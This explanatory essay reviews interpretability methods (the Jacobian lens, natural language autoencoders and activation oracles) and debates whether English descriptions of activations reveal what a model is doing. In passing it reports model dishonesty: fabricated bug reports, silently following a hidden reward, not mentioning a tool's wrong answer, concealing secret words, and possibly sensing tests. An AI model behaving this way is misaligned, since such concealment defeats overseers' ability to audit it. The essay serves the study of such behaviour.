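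Another experiment tested whether changing what a model would say changes how it thinks. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it on reports about software bugs that it had fabricated, without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 word vectors related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. This is good evidence that the training worked partly through those vectors. Nanda thinks the experiment provides little support for the theory as a whole, because several other theories could have predicted that such training would work.

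Dehaene and Naccache see a possible link with the language of thought. At most positions in the middle layers, a few words score far higher than the rest, which they say one would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They also suggested testing whether contents enter the J-space all at once. The researchers then gave the model mixtures of two countries' input vectors, such as 40 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, it was mostly close to the activation for one country or the other. Discrete constituents are one mark of a language-like format, but a model could represent Ann and Ben discretely without representing which of them was the teacher.

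### One workspace or separate patterns

In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited "global workspace" that makes it available to many specialised brain processes. The researchers think the J-space plays a similar role in the model. As part of their evidence, they identified attention heads that copy J-space contents from one token to later ones. Disabling the most effective 1 per cent of the heads in the middle layers reduced how often the model reported injected concepts from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling other heads did not reduce it.

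Butlin and his co-authors accept that the model has a set of states that it can both report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these states form a single system. The lens selects all of them for their effect on future words, so they may have little else in common. If they do form one system, the model might be able to draw on all of them when it reports what it is thinking. If they depend on separate mechanisms, it may be able to report each one only when asked the right question. The commentators also disagree about whether a global workspace would be enough for conscious experience, but a report could match a state whichever side is right.

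Nanda's team replicated what he considers the core claims on Qwen, using only 25 texts to build the lens. Swapping word vectors had a weak effect on which item the model named, and telling it to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect on the lens. The multilingual results held up. But on two-step questions, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the middle steps, so those results do not show that Qwen used a separate middle step. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed to replicate, perhaps because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The evidence about order therefore still comes mainly from Claude models, but Anthropic has released code for the method, so others can try these experiments on open models.

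### Testing for a hidden grammar

Researchers could test whether the model represents grammatical roles as well as the listed words by using sentences that give the same list. Suppose a model reads "Ben taught Ann" and then has to say who gave the lessons. Researchers could take its activations for "Ann taught Ben", split them into the J-space part and the remainder, and transplant one part at a time. If the J-space part alone changed the answer from Ben to Ann, the strengths of the word vectors, or the layers at which they appear, would carry the roles. If only the remainder changed the answer, the roles would be stored in patterns that the lens cannot translate into words. This is plausible because many of the features outside the J-space concern syntax. The researchers would have to keep the model from attending to the original sentence, since it could otherwise find the answer there.

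The model could have memorised a separate pattern for each pair of people, so a changed answer would not be enough to show a grammar. Researchers would also need to find the edit that turns Ann from teacher into learner and apply it to Carol, whom they had not used to find it. If the edit made Carol the learner too, the model would have a role that it could combine with different names. They could then ask the model whom it had been thinking of as the learner. If its answer changed with the edit, the model could report how a thought is arranged as well as what it is about.

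## Whether an English description of an activation says what the activation does

The Jacobian lens gives only a list of words for each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that produces several phrases instead. These phrases can include claims about what the model is doing, for example that it is planning a rhyme.

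### From a vector to English and back

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is English text.

1. Researchers take an activation from one layer of the model they want to study, usually a middle or late one.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes four or five short pieces of text.
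3. A second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the text, without access to the activation, and produces a vector.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer match.

The researchers measure success as the share of variance recovered:

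1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean).

If the error is 0.15 and the distance from the mean is 0.50, the share is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give a share of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Where the sentences come from

The reconstruction score doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction continued to improve. To counter this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off partway and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This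 warm start recovered about 30 to 40% of the variance. In the main training, they also added a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start.

Much of the descriptions' form therefore comes from the instructions for the summaries. Each summary had to list four or five features, starting with the most important for predicting the next token and ending with one about the very end of the passage. The trained verbalizers still write four or five snippets, and in the published examples the last one is often about the final token. So the number, order and grammar of the snippets are not evidence about the structure of the activation.

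Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the recovered share only slightly. Scrambling individual words had a larger effect when Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It moved the rebuilt vector about 15 per cent as far as a description of a different conversation would have, compared with 2 per cent for a typical paraphrase. A reconstructor that reads English should be sensitive to word order, but the activation itself need not have any such order, as the measurement view would predict.

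### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld object that the training cannot support such a strong reading. Their argument has three premises:

1. The reconstruction score measures only how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
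2. A text can score well by identifying the activation, which means giving the reconstructor enough information to locate it among other activations.
3. A text can identify an activation and still be wrong about its role in producing the output.
4. So a high score does not show that the text is right about the role.

Suppose we describe a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the first claim alone. If we changed the second claim to say that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt vector, whether or not the claim was true.

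Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an intervention by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the claim that the model used Texas as a step, because the answer could have stayed "Austin".

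If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from a description, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would score the same, though only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld accept that a real activation carries more than Texas, so the two phrases would not score exactly the same.

A defender could use this concession to argue that an activation containing a plan should differ from one that doesn't, so mentioning the plan should help to rebuild the activation. True descriptions would then score better on the whole. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this when they deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones did. But deleting false claims related to the text also raised it more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that a claim can improve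 the score by being on topic, even if it is false. All these claims were about the text the model had read, not about its processing. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved.

Better training might not remove the whole problem. According to Denamganaï's analysis, we can confirm a claim from an activation only if the claim is true of every run of the model that would produce that activation. For example, a model might produce the same activation for 21 by adding 4 and 17 or by copying 21 from the text. We could not reliably tell which had happened from a description based on that activation alone. In practice the two runs would probably leave different traces, but this is not guaranteed.

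### What steering adds

Besides using the reconstruction score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about the man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the description of the activation at the line break suggested a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original text's vector from the edited text's, and added the result to the model's activation, as in concept injection.

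With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

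The added vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one token in the prompt and steered the model with the average difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, although the edit did not supply any number as an answer. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and other small details, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

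Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer. A push towards "penalty" might also change the answer even if the model had made no use of the original state. Still, the edit made odd numbers more common, as the description implied it would. That result is evidence about the state's role, but it comes from the steering, so another description with the same reconstruction score and no such test would lack that evidence.

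Descriptions can also be right about a process. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers separately traced the model's features and found that it had computed the answer in advance and gave it more weight than the tool's result.

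Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods, and advise reading them for themes. Broad claims about a text are more often true than specific details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. This advice is sensible for working out what a model is representing, but repetition is weaker evidence about what a state does, because a verbalizer could make the same mistake at every token. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers agreed that they had chosen stockings for their quality, although the stockings were identical.

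Descriptions are harder to check in some of the cases that matter most to auditors, such as whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the model was taking one, and tended to mention them less when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would vary in the same way.

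### Telling a true description from a near miss

Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. Each of 40 descriptions was compared with eight written for other conversations, and the right one won all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with a single claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original won only 60.2 per cent of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is compatible with guessing.

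Changing one claim in the description increased the error in the rebuilt vector by only 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The judge therefore penalised new wording much more than a false claim.

These results fit Šekrst and Geld's argument well, but they come from one small model, and the harder test used only 35 conversations. Denamganaï also assumed that the original descriptions were true. Since verbalizers often get details wrong, some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions, which would push the result towards chance. Every altered claim was about the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's processing.

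Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to testing whether a description captures an activation's effects. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. Another model then had to judge this from a description of the activation at the square.

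Its scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not over the next 400, and giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and positions did not help. On mathematics problems that the model answered without writing out its steps, the descriptions mentioned a plausible method less often as training went on, even though reconstruction kept improving. This measure accepted any plausible method, whether or not the model had used it, but the result is still direct evidence that reconstruction scores can improve without the explanations improving.

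Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study in which several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Models that answer questions about activations

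Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations into prompts alongside questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the model on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered the instructions a model had received, properties of a text, and the words just before or after an activation.

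They tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read the model's internal states. An oracle's training rewards correct answers, so the objection about reconstruction does not apply directly. But those answers are mostly about texts and instructions, so the oracle has to generalise to questions about what an activation causes, and its training does not ensure that it will answer them correctly.

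An oracle may also recover nearby text from the activation and answer from that text, a problem called text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tasks designed to rule this out, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them. When predicting a model's answer to an arithmetic problem, for instance, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle scored 0.55 when predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B, where guessing would score 0.5.

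Natural language autoencoders can do more than text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares models trained to conceal the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" on the same text. The descriptions differed with the hidden word and named it at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Because the text was the same, these differences must have come from the models' states. But naming a hidden word only identifies something in the state and doesn't show how the model uses it.

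Another advantage of unprompted descriptions is that no question suggests an answer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. An oracle that was asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could have guessed yes from the question. The researchers also trained their own oracles and found that simple wording changes shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent.

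### Testing the described role

Šekrst and Geld propose editing only the part of a description that concerns the state's role. If the edit leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that part. If the activation changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the edited description implies. The test would take few resources, but it relies on the reconstructor to turn a claim about a role into the right vector.

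A more direct test would leave the reconstructor out. Researchers could collect many questions like the one about Dallas, in which a representation of the state is active before the model answers. The model may use that representation to find the capital in some cases, and in others go straight from the city to the capital by a memorised association, leaving the state representation unused. A judge would read the description of each activation and predict whether removing the state representation would change the answer.

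The researchers would then remove the Texas representation from the original model and compare the results with the judge's predictions. Removing Texas would be better than replacing it with California, because adding California might push the model towards "Sacramento" even if it had not been using Texas. Descriptions that only identified the activation would mention Texas whether or not the model was using it, so they would not help the judge tell the two cases apart. A second judge should also predict the results from the question and answer alone, since their wording might give the results away. We could conclude that the descriptions contain information about the state's role only if they helped the first judge predict better than the second.
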